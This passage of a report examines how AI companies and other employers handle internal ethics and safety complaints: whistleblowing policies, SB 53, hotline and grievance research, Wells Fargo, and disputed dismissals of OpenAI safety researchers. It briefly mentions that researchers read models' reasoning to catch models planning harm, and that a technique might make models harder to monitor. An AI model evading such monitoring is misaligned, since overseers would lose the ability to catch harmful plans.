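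The promises of anonymity and protection are not new. OpenAI (2026) dated the Integrity Line to April 2024 when it announced the revised policy. In the October 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) had already told employees that they should feel free to raise issues "without fear of reprisal". Stelling and colleagues graded only companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, and OpenAI's framework did not itself guarantee either protection. OpenAI could therefore get little credit on that point, even though it had made these promises elsewhere.

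### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's published route is narrower but gives its board a more regular role. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report possible violations of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients, including the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. This matters because the officer also approves decisions to release models.

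Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed violations and keep a record of its findings. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed violation that involves a serious safety risk. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. This could let directors notice that several employees had complained about the same kind of test, even if the company had found no violation in any single case.

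The researcher would still have to show that the disputed test might break the policy. Anthropic promises to be candid in its risk reports and to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Hiding 30 crashes would look like a breach of those promises, while openly counting them as failures might be only a questionable judgment.

She might do better by commenting on the risk report. Anthropic asks for internal criticism of each draft and sends that criticism to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer before they approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterward. This lets an employee object without accusing anyone of a violation. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and analyzes only some new models separately, so commenting may not help with a release three weeks away.

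Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The updated rules for reporting violations that Anthropic (2026) published in March let employees make informal inquiries before filing a report. Ombuds offices offer a similar service, but Anthropic has not said that the people who answer these inquiries are independent of management.

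AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy because they do not cover every violation of law or all misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy. Anthropic handles the rest under other policies, which it had not published when AIWI examined the rules. Outsiders therefore can't judge those policies, though employees may be able to read them.

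### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

OpenAI was unusual in 2025 for publishing its full whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), based on the nonprofit's survey of companies, reports that xAI and Anthropic had policies they had not made public, while the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. In an earlier survey, Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy applied only to its own employees, so a contractor who tests a model for xAI might have no protection under it.

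Google, Microsoft and Meta publish general codes of conduct, which are long-standing corporate rules about matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest. The codes forbid retaliation and give employees several ways to report violations, including anonymously. US law also requires publicly traded companies to accept anonymous employee complaints about questionable accounting. A Google researcher can use the ordinary channels to report a breach of safety policy, but Google's code provides no panel to settle technical disputes.

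At Microsoft, the researcher could take the disputed cyberattack test to the Trusted Technology Review, since it doesn't require her to allege misconduct. Microsoft has not published how many concerns raised there changed a decision.

The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic mention no ombuds office, and there is no public sign of one at Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Any of these companies could create one without changing who approves its models. An ombuds office would probably be most useful to employees who are unsure whether their concern is serious. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, though it has an interest in stressing the problem because it campaigns for companies to publish those policies. A confidential adviser could tell employees about the policies, explain them and help build trust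 in them.

### California's rules for internal channels

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules. Those rules include following the company's own published safety framework.

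The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. These duties apply regardless of the company's own policy, so an OpenAI employee who reports a qualifying safety concern is entitled to monthly updates, even though OpenAI's policy provides only for a message when the review ends.

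The law covers a small part of the work of ethics and safety staff. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a listed type, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who finds that a hiring model discriminates against thousands of applicants would usually have to use another route.

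The required channel is also open only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a danger by accident may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The change leaves out many outside testers, who may see a model's worst behavior before most employees do.

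The researcher in the invented case would probably qualify, because testing for dangerous abilities is her job. She could report that the company had underestimated the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, or that it had broken its published framework by releasing a model that had reached the 50 percent level. But SB 53 does not require the company to use independent experts, finish its investigation by a certain date or delay the release. If she reported three weeks before the launch, her first monthly update might arrive more than a week after customers started using the model. The directors might not see her report for another two months.

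## What the record of hotlines, grievance systems and ombuds offices shows

AI companies have published very little about how well their channels for raising concerns work. Other employers have run hotlines and grievance procedures for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether companies respond to complaints, whether complaints lead to change and what happens to the people who make them. Nearly all of this research concerns fraud, harassment and discrimination, so it is better evidence of how companies treat employees who complain than of how they could settle a dispute over a model's safety.

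### How often employees report problems

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) is the largest collection of figures. It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025.

| Measure | 2025 figure |
|---|---:|
| Reports per 100 employees at the median organization | 1.65 |
| Range for the middle 80 percent of organizations | 0.3 to 13.6 |
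| Share of reports made anonymously (median) | 55% |
| Share of reports substantiated (median) | 44% |
| Share substantiated when the reporter gave a name | 50% |
| Share substantiated when the reporter was anonymous | 34% |
| Median time to close a case | 28 days |
| Reports mainly about retaliation, as a share of all reports | 1.2% |
| Share of retaliation reports substantiated | 16% |

NAVEX sells hotlines and software for managing complaints, so it benefits when companies see heavy hotline use as a good sign. It still published some unflattering results, including a rise in the median time to close a case from 21 days to 28. Safecall (2026), another vendor with the same interest, found a 56 percent rate of anonymity, similar to NAVEX's.

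The figures also depend on which organizations NAVEX includes and which complaints those organizations record. NAVEX leaves out organizations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company with 200 employees appears only if it received at least five reports per 100 employees. The median was 2.36 reports per 100 employees among organizations that record complaints from every source, including conversations with managers, and 1.06 among those that track only their website and telephone line.

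The substantiation rate leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 allegations, confirms 31, rejects 39 and cannot settle the other 30. Its substantiation rate is 31 out of 70, or 44 percent, although it confirmed fewer than a third of the allegations. Anonymous reports have a lower substantiation rate, but this doesn't prove that anonymous reporters are less truthful, since they are harder to question.

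The retaliation figures are the most worrying. Investigators confirmed reports of retaliation much less often than the typical report, perhaps because a manager can usually give another reason for a bad review or a transfer. There were also few such reports, but someone who has just suffered for using a company's channel has little reason to use it again, and NAVEX itself warns that a small number of reports does not mean a low risk of retaliation.

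### Why more reports can mean more trust

The number of reports depends on how much misconduct occurs and how much of it employees are willing to report. In this invented example, three companies have 1,000 employees each, and every report describes a different incident.

| Company | Incidents | Share reported | Reports | Reports per 100 employees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 25% | 10 | 1.0 |
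| B | 20 | 80% | 16 | 1.6 |
| C | 64 | 25% | 16 | 1.6 |

Company B has half as much misconduct as company A but receives more reports, because its employees trust the hotline. Company C receives as many reports as company B but has more than three times as much misconduct, so a director who saw only the number of reports could not tell which of the two had more misconduct.

A confidential survey could help by asking employees whether they had seen misconduct in the past year and whether they had reported it. Changes in the number of reports are also easier to interpret if the company knows what else changed. If reports jump the month after the company advertises its hotline, the likely reason is that more employees know about it. A jump in one department after a new manager arrives deserves an investigation.

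### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether companies with busier hotlines get into more trouble. They used nearly two million NAVEX reports from about 1,000 public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. They did not see names or the text of the reports but could measure how actively each company's employees used the system.

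Companies with more active systems had fewer lawsuits afterward. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave results from an early version of their study. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. U4, an anti-corruption research center, notes that the version published in 2020 also linked heavier use to fewer and smaller government fines.

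Stubben and Welch think that reports help managers deal with problems before they grow. But better-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance, and those whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings, used their hotlines less. All the companies were NAVEX customers, so the study compares heavy use of a hotline with light use and cannot show what would happen without one.

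Fewer lawsuits could also mean that companies had placated the people who complained without fixing the underlying problem. Stubben and Welch found no relationship between hotline use and outside whistleblowing, which is some evidence that this isn't the main explanation, because placated employees would probably take fewer complaints to regulators. The safest conclusion is that a large number of reports is not, by itself, a sign of a badly run company.

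### Whether anyone answers

For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies to test their hotlines. The inquiries described possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked what to do. At a fifth of the companies, he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that rejected messages or a link to the wrong website. Regulators had not usually checked whether the legally required channels for accounting complaints worked.

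More than 90 percent of the companies responded promptly, and they answered questions about harassment and discrimination as readily as those about financial misconduct. This is evidence that most hotlines do not exist only for show. But 13 percent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and these companies were more likely to have the characteristics that predict weak financial controls. When Soltes asked about the possible bribe, companies with those characteristics tended to tell him to go ahead without first asking him for more information.

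Replying to a report is also only the first step in investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. One theft scheme drew more than seven calls over two years and cost more than $100,000. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

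How well a whistleblowing system works also depends on how the company punishes misconduct. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that such systems can make a company look compliant while misconduct is common. The paper introduces a laboratory method for testing these systems, and its experiment examined them under mild and hesitant punishment, which the researchers consider the usual situation in companies.

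### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had an ethics hotline, a rule against retaliation and a unit that investigated misconduct. Its branches had aggressive sales targets, and some employees met them by opening accounts and ordering credit cards that customers had not requested. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices. The following year it estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorized.

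Wells Fargo employees had complained about sales incentives for years. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, reviewed its own supervision and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the incentives. The examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, why there were so many. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which were then investigated and resolved. Her answer treated the high number of complaints as a good sign, and the regulator found no sign that its examiners had tested that explanation.

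Some Wells Fargo employees who used the bank's hotline lost their jobs. Bill Bado told CNNMoney in 2016 that he had called it and emailed human resources about orders to open fake accounts. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, giving lateness as the reason. It had dismissed a manager in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the hotline. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire the manager and pay him about $5.4 million. Wells Fargo disputed the order.

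The bank's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate and published their report in April 2017. They said a limited review had not yet found a pattern of retaliation against branch employees who complained about sales practices. That finding does not contradict the individual cases, since a company can punish some complainants without having a policy of doing so. The directors also had an interest in how the scandal looked.

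Soltes cites Wells Fargo's 2017 report for the claim that officers took no steps to follow up on numerous hotline reports. According to the directors, however, the bank did investigate many cases and dismissed many of the employees involved, but senior managers treated each case as one employee's wrongdoing and did not seriously ask whether the targets were causing it. The directors also said that the bank's legal, personnel and risk departments were too deferential to the branch business and often saw only part of the problem.

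At least one group of staff, the bank's internal investigators, did identify the cause. They reported in 2004 that cases of sales manipulation had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping its sales goals. Doing so would have changed how the branches earned money, while dismissing a dishonest banker cost the company little by comparison. The bank kept the goals until the scandal in 2016.

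An AI company could make the same mistake with safety complaints. If several researchers report that colleagues have skipped tests, the company can discipline those colleagues and close each case. But if they skipped the tests because executives allowed one week for a month of work, more people will skip them before the next release. Someone with enough authority to question the schedule has to compare the cases.

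### What happens to people who file grievances

Filing a grievance can hurt an employee's career even where the procedure is well established. In *Dispute Resolution in the Nonunion Firm*, Lewin (1987) studied appeals at three large American companies from 1980 to 1983. After the companies settled the cases, employees who had filed appeals received lower performance ratings, won fewer promotions and left more often than a matched group of colleagues who had not. Their supervisors fared worse in the same ways than supervisors whose staff had not filed.

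Managers may have punished the people who filed, or those employees may already have been doing worse in ways that personnel records do not capture and would have fallen behind anyway. The results for supervisors are also ambiguous, because a grievance may reveal a bad manager or damage the reputation of a good one. Either way, supervisors have a reason to discourage staff from filing.

Lewin also found that employees were more likely to win at higher levels of the procedure, but that few appeals got that far. The higher win rate may be partly because employees with weak cases give up sooner. Alexander Colvin found in *The Dual Transformation of Workplace Dispute Resolution* (2003) that non-union workplaces had higher grievance rates when people other than managers made the decisions. Employees may file more grievances because they trust such procedures more, though workplaces with more conflict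 may also be more likely to adopt them.

To study effects on the whole workforce, Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, followed 805 American employers from 1971 to 2002 to see how the share of women in management changed after a company introduced a harassment complaint procedure. Harassment is hard to measure, but it often causes women to quit, so a procedure that reduced it should have kept more of them in management.

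On average, the procedures had no statistically significant effect except on Asian-American women, whose share fell. But at the quarter of workplaces with the fewest women managers, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management all fell significantly. In *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*, Dobbin and Kalev (2020) put the declines at 14 percent for Black women and 10 percent for each of the other two groups. These are relative declines from small shares. Black women held 1.8 percent of management jobs at the average workplace in 2002, so a 14 percent fall would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

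The 2020 article, written for managers, says that the total number of women in management declined after companies adopted these procedures, but the averages in the 2019 paper do not establish that. Dobbin and Kalev compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for many other policies, but a company might have introduced a procedure because harassment was getting worse. They also relied on what employers recalled in 2002 about policies adopted up to three decades earlier.

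Retaliation is a plausible reason for the declines. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of federal workers in which 66 percent of women who had filed harassment complaints said they had faced retaliation. They also argue that women managers are more likely to believe a complaint, which would explain why the declines were smaller or absent for minority women where more managers were women. Training managers to recognize harassment was followed by gains for several groups of women but did not improve the effect of the grievance procedure.

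A change at the US Postal Service is a stronger test of whether encouraging complaints makes a difference. In November 2018, the service moved discrimination complaints from telephone and mail to a mainly online system. Narayan (2024), in *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, compared counties with better and worse internet access before and after the change, and found that complaints involving sex discrimination rose by about 40 percent, mostly in counties with better access.

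The extra complaints did not detectably change the gaps between men and women in hiring, promotion or departures. Narayan's estimates suggest that 10 percent more complaints would change women's share of hires or departures by less than 1 percent. The Postal Service is heavily unionized and regulated, which may give complainants more protection than they would have at a technology company. Narayan studied heavier use of an existing procedure, while Dobbin and Kalev studied the introduction of new ones, so both results can be correct. Neither result suggests that making complaints easier to file is enough to change how a workplace treats people.

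### How investigators redefine a complaint

The people who handle complaints can change what a dispute is about. For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) interviewed complaint handlers at ten large organizations in the American Midwest, including a bank, two hospitals and a government agency. Nine of the ten said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure. All of them also considered dealing with discrimination complaints good management.

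The handlers often worked quickly and took complaints seriously. Six said they usually finished within two weeks, and two said they acted almost as if the employer had to prove its innocence. But they made little direct use of discrimination law when deciding cases. The published article, *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), concluded that handlers tended to recast discrimination claims as ordinary management problems. A handler might see a personality conflict or poor communication, and help the two people work together again.

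This can help an employee whose claim would fail in court, but it can also leave the cause in place. If a manager denies promotions to women and one of them complains, the company can transfer her to another department without deciding whether he discriminated. She may be satisfied, but the women who remain are still unprotected. The study is small. The handlers were describing their own work and had reason to present it favorably, so their candor about avoiding lawsuits is more believable.

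Complaints about AI safety could end the same way. A researcher who says that a test hides a model's dangerous abilities might get a meeting with her manager, a new reporting line or an apology for the tone of an email. Each could be a reasonable response to a workplace conflict, but the company would still be using the same test.

Evidence from technology companies is thinner and comes mainly from scandals and lawsuits. Court filings in a discrimination case against Microsoft, reported by Reuters in 2018, showed that women in technical jobs there made 238 internal complaints of discrimination or harassment between 2010 and 2016. The company judged only one of the 118 sex discrimination complaints to be well founded. Microsoft said it had a robust system for investigating employees' concerns.

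Investigators at the organizations in NAVEX's 2025 data substantiated 32 percent of discrimination reports. The comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ, and lawyers suing Microsoft chose which figures to highlight. Still, definitions alone can't easily explain why Microsoft's rate was below 1 percent. Either its employees were unusually bad at recognizing discrimination or its investigators demanded an unusual amount of proof.

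Uber had a similar problem with harassment complaints. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote that human resources had refused to punish a manager who propositioned her, telling her he was a high performer and this was his first offense. She later met other women who said they had reported the same man. A law firm then reviewed 215 complaints at the company. Uber dismissed more than 20 employees and took no action on 100 of the complaints. The review shows that many cases needed a second look, but not how many of the original decisions were wrong.

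### Evidence on ombuds offices

Uber also hired the former attorney general Eric Holder to investigate its culture. Dobbin and Kalev report that he recommended an ombuds office and that Uber's board agreed to create one. They say 13 percent of American companies have such an office, including American Express, Chevron and Nike. They give no figures on whether Uber's office reduced harassment or changed any decision.

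There is better evidence that employees want this kind of help. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology created an ombuds office in 1973 to handle harassment and related complaints, and by the early 1980s it was receiving 500 complaints a year. More than 90 percent of complainants wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75 percent feared that a formal complaint would lead to reprisals or rejection. People who prefer confidentiality are more likely to visit a confidential office, so these figures do not represent the whole university. Complaints also rose at the University of Pennsylvania after it announced that its ombuds office would handle harassment.

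The most impressive satisfaction figure in this field comes from a mediation program rather than an ombuds office. In an online research brief, Dobbin and Kalev describe a study of the Postal Service's mediation program in which 90 percent of participants were satisfied and 30 percent of complainants received an apology. Mediators bring the two sides together, whereas many people visit an ombuds without ever telling the other side. A person can also be satisfied with a fair conversation that changes nothing. Dobbin and Kalev recommend ombuds offices but say researchers need to learn more about how well they work.

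Confidentiality makes it difficult to measure the effect of an ombuds office. An evaluator would want to know who visited, what they complained about, what happened to them and how similar employees fared without help, but an ombuds has to keep such details secret. The office can publish how many people used it, by department or subject, but those totals don't show what would have happened without it.

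Claims that an ombuds saves money are weak for the same reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office costs $500,000 a year and its ombuds believes 10 of 200 visitors would otherwise have sued, at an average cost of $100,000. The office appears to save $1 million, twice what it costs. If only two would have sued, it saves $200,000, which is less than it costs. Real estimates also depend on a guess about how many visitors would have sued, because nobody can ask them without knowing who they are.

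A company could learn more without breaking confidentiality by opening the office to a random half of its divisions, and to the rest a year later. During that year it could compare the two groups' resignations, formal complaints and answers to an anonymous survey about whether people feel safe raising concerns. A large company might detect a difference, but a laboratory with a few dozen safety staff probably could not, because one or two resignations would swing the result.

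### Disputes in which nobody broke a rule

Investigators substantiate reports most often when they can compare someone's conduct with a rule. In NAVEX's data, they substantiated 74 percent of reports about misused company assets and 73 percent of those about confidential information, but 32 percent of those about discrimination, which often require a judgment about a manager's reasons. Disagreements over AI ethics and safety often require even more judgment, as these hypothetical complaints illustrate.

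| Complaint | What an investigator can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A manager deleted failed tests from a safety report | The original results and who edited the report | Very little |
| A team released a model without a required approval | Whether the approval exists | Whether the delay would have prevented harm |
| A test counts software crashes as failed attacks | Whether the report disclosed the crashes | Whether real attackers would overcome them |
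| A chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it | How often and how long people use it | How much dependence is acceptable |
| The company should refuse a lawful military contract | Who approved it and what they knew | Whether the work is right |

The first two complaints suit a hotline, even though they concern AI. The evidence on hotlines therefore applies best to misconduct within the safety process, such as falsified results, skipped approvals and lies to a release committee. The other complaints fit less well. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, none of which is for good-faith disagreement about risk. Companies might file such a report under product quality and safety, or under "Other", which they have also used for minor complaints such as too few snacks in the break room.

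The substantiation rate is a bad measure of these disagreements. Suppose a researcher objects to ten releases because she thinks each has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, and her estimates are correct. On average, only one release will cause harm, and there is a 35 percent chance that none will. If none does, a company that judged her by results might conclude that she had raised ten false alarms. To assess her judgment, the company would need to record her estimates and reasons at the time, then compare many such forecasts with what happened.

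The number of reports is no more useful for a small team. At NAVEX's median rate, 50 safety employees would make fewer than one report a year. Even if they trusted the channel completely, they would make none in about four years out of ten. A board that saw zero reports could not tell whether its safety staff were content, afraid or settling their disagreements in meetings.

The findings about careers probably carry over. A manager may resent an employee who delays a launch as much as one who files a grievance about a promotion, and can punish either through ratings and assignments. Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees reported poor reviews after formal technical disagreements, which suggests that retaliation is not limited to people who allege misconduct. A researcher who objects to a colleague's method may still face less hostility than someone who accuses a colleague of harassment,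 so Lewin's and Dobbin and Kalev's results don't show how large the effect would be.

Companies can make some disputes about judgment easier to investigate by adopting procedural rules. If a release report must include the testing staff's written objections, an executive who omits one has broken a rule, and an ordinary investigator can quickly establish that.

Soltes's method would also work at an AI company. Directors could have someone submit realistic safety concerns through the channel and record how long an answer took, whether it came from a person who understood the problem, and whether the concern reached anyone who could delay a release. They would have to warn the people who run the channel that tests might occur, and stop each test before it disrupted a real launch. The tests would reveal a broken channel within weeks, without waiting for an employee to discover it.

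## Dismissal, confidentiality rules and legal protection

When an AI company dismisses a safety researcher soon after the researcher has criticized it in public, the company may cite a breach of confidentiality while the researcher says the criticism was the real reason. Outsiders can seldom tell who is right, because most of the evidence is in personnel files and private messages.

### How a dispute about safety becomes one about conduct

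Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason that no law or contract forbids, usually without having to explain why. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't prevent a private company from dismissing its critics, because it restricts only the government. An employee who believes they were dismissed for giving a safety warning therefore has to find a law that protected that particular warning.

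AI companies have good reasons for strict confidentiality rules. A model's design may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and details of an unfixed security flaw could help a hacker. But the same rules cover much of what safety researchers know, including test results and the causes of accidents. Some of these researchers have to talk to outside evaluators and colleagues at other companies. They must judge in each conversation what to leave out, and someone who does this for years will probably say something that could count as a breach under a strict reading of the rules.

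Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 employees of a company regularly talk to outside researchers, and that 30 percent of them have broken confidentiality rules in some small way. Ten of the 200 have criticized the company publicly. If the company searches only those ten critics' messages, it will find about three who broke the rules, as it would among any other ten, and it can truthfully say that it dismissed them for doing so. Outsiders would see the same result if the company had instead discovered a serious leak, searched everyone who had access to the information, and found that the three people responsible happened to be critics.

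A company can prove that an employee broke a rule and still have dismissed them for another reason. Outsiders could judge the reason better if they knew what prompted the investigation and how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. The company has those records but also has privacy and legal reasons not to publish them. The former employee may be unable to quote the conversations that would clear them without breaking the confidentiality agreement again.

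AI companies may also dismiss safety staff over alleged misconduct that does not involve secrets. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed a top safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

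### OpenAI's disputes in 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that those who refused could lose stock they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade any mention of its existence. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* lists the agreements among the concerns Piper raised as the leaders of that team left. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million.

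Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' stock. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's earned stock away. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. But the agreement could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because anyone who spoke publicly risked losing most of their savings.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring resembles the later dispute more closely. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported it in April 2024. Two months later, Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said on a podcast that OpenAI had told him a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent the board. The memo warned that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

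The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive details and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Both sides agreed that he had shared a document, so the dispute was about whether other employees could have done the same without being fired.

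### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI did not identify the organization or the information, and said only that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes the first day's coverage.

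The Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition to the US government popularized.

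All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent. Wang warned against rushing toward AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The posts may have given OpenAI a motive to punish them. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on pacing, and the company evidently did not dismiss most of them, so criticism alone is unlikely to explain why it chose these three.

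### What the three researchers say

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. By his account, the company did not tell him what he had said wrong and put nothing in writing.

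Korbak, Wang and Balesni later sent a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

Balesni's main project was an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps to catch models planning something harmful. Negotiating the agreement required Balesni to talk to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about the work, and Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared documents. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes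 his account of the exit call, in which OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he said he had never done.

According to Wang, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so and she couldn't remove it herself. Her software mixed the executive's messages with her own. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

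In the letter, the three also denied two other accusations. In September, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that might make the models harder to monitor. The three said that they were not its source and that the article had harmed their own efforts to reach an agreement with other companies. They also wrote that they had heard rumors about a shared memo meant for the board, but had no chance to respond because OpenAI never asked them about it.

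### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has said more about how much misconduct it found than about what kind. It told NPR that the employees had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Both statements could be true if Korbak's contacts with METR were one of several problems. But Korbak said OpenAI gave him no other reason, so either the company did not tell him all its reasons or his account is incomplete.

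In a statement on October 9, OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also denied in the statement that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

According to later reports on the investigation, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs.

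Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People can use them to hide misconduct, but many use them for privacy, and someone discussing security flaws might use them to keep the discussion from hackers. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access to internal records about the Hugging Face attack, so talking to someone at Redwood was not improper in itself, though Greenblatt may not have had permission to see everything the three knew.

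OpenAI also had reasons for suspicion unrelated to criticism. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that had recently dealt with an alleged spy and a damaging news story might punish careless handling of information more severely than before. That would explain why the dismissals were abrupt even if OpenAI had no plan to silence safety staff, but it would also support the researchers' complaint that the rules had changed without warning.

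### What would settle it

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited its rules on sensitive information as the reason. Both also say outside evaluators should have access to the company. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules, how clear the rules were and whether something else influenced the decision.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Evidence that would help |
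|---|---|---|---|
| Did they give confidential information to outsiders? | They mishandled sensitive information, which it has not described | They never did | The messages and documents they sent, and what OpenAI had approved for sharing |
| Were the rules clear? | The policies were clear | OpenAI was still writing some of them | Dated copies of the policies, and managers' replies when the researchers asked for guidance |
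| Did Wang misuse the executive's email? | It has given no details in public | She opened a message by accident and reported it | Access logs, her requests to IT and her message to the executive |
| Did their safety work or criticism contribute? | No | Yes | What prompted the investigation, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same things |

Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because computer systems normally record when someone opens a message and her requests to IT should be dated. If the records show that she briefly opened one sensitive message and reported it within minutes, dismissal would look harsh unless OpenAI had found something else. If they show that she repeatedly opened the executive's messages, her version of events would be much less credible.

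The Signal chats will be harder to reconstruct because, if the messages have vanished from everyone's phones, an investigator would have to rely on the memories of the participants, all of whom have an interest in the result. Even with a full record, the parties would still disagree about what counted as sensitive, as they did in Aschenbrenner's case.

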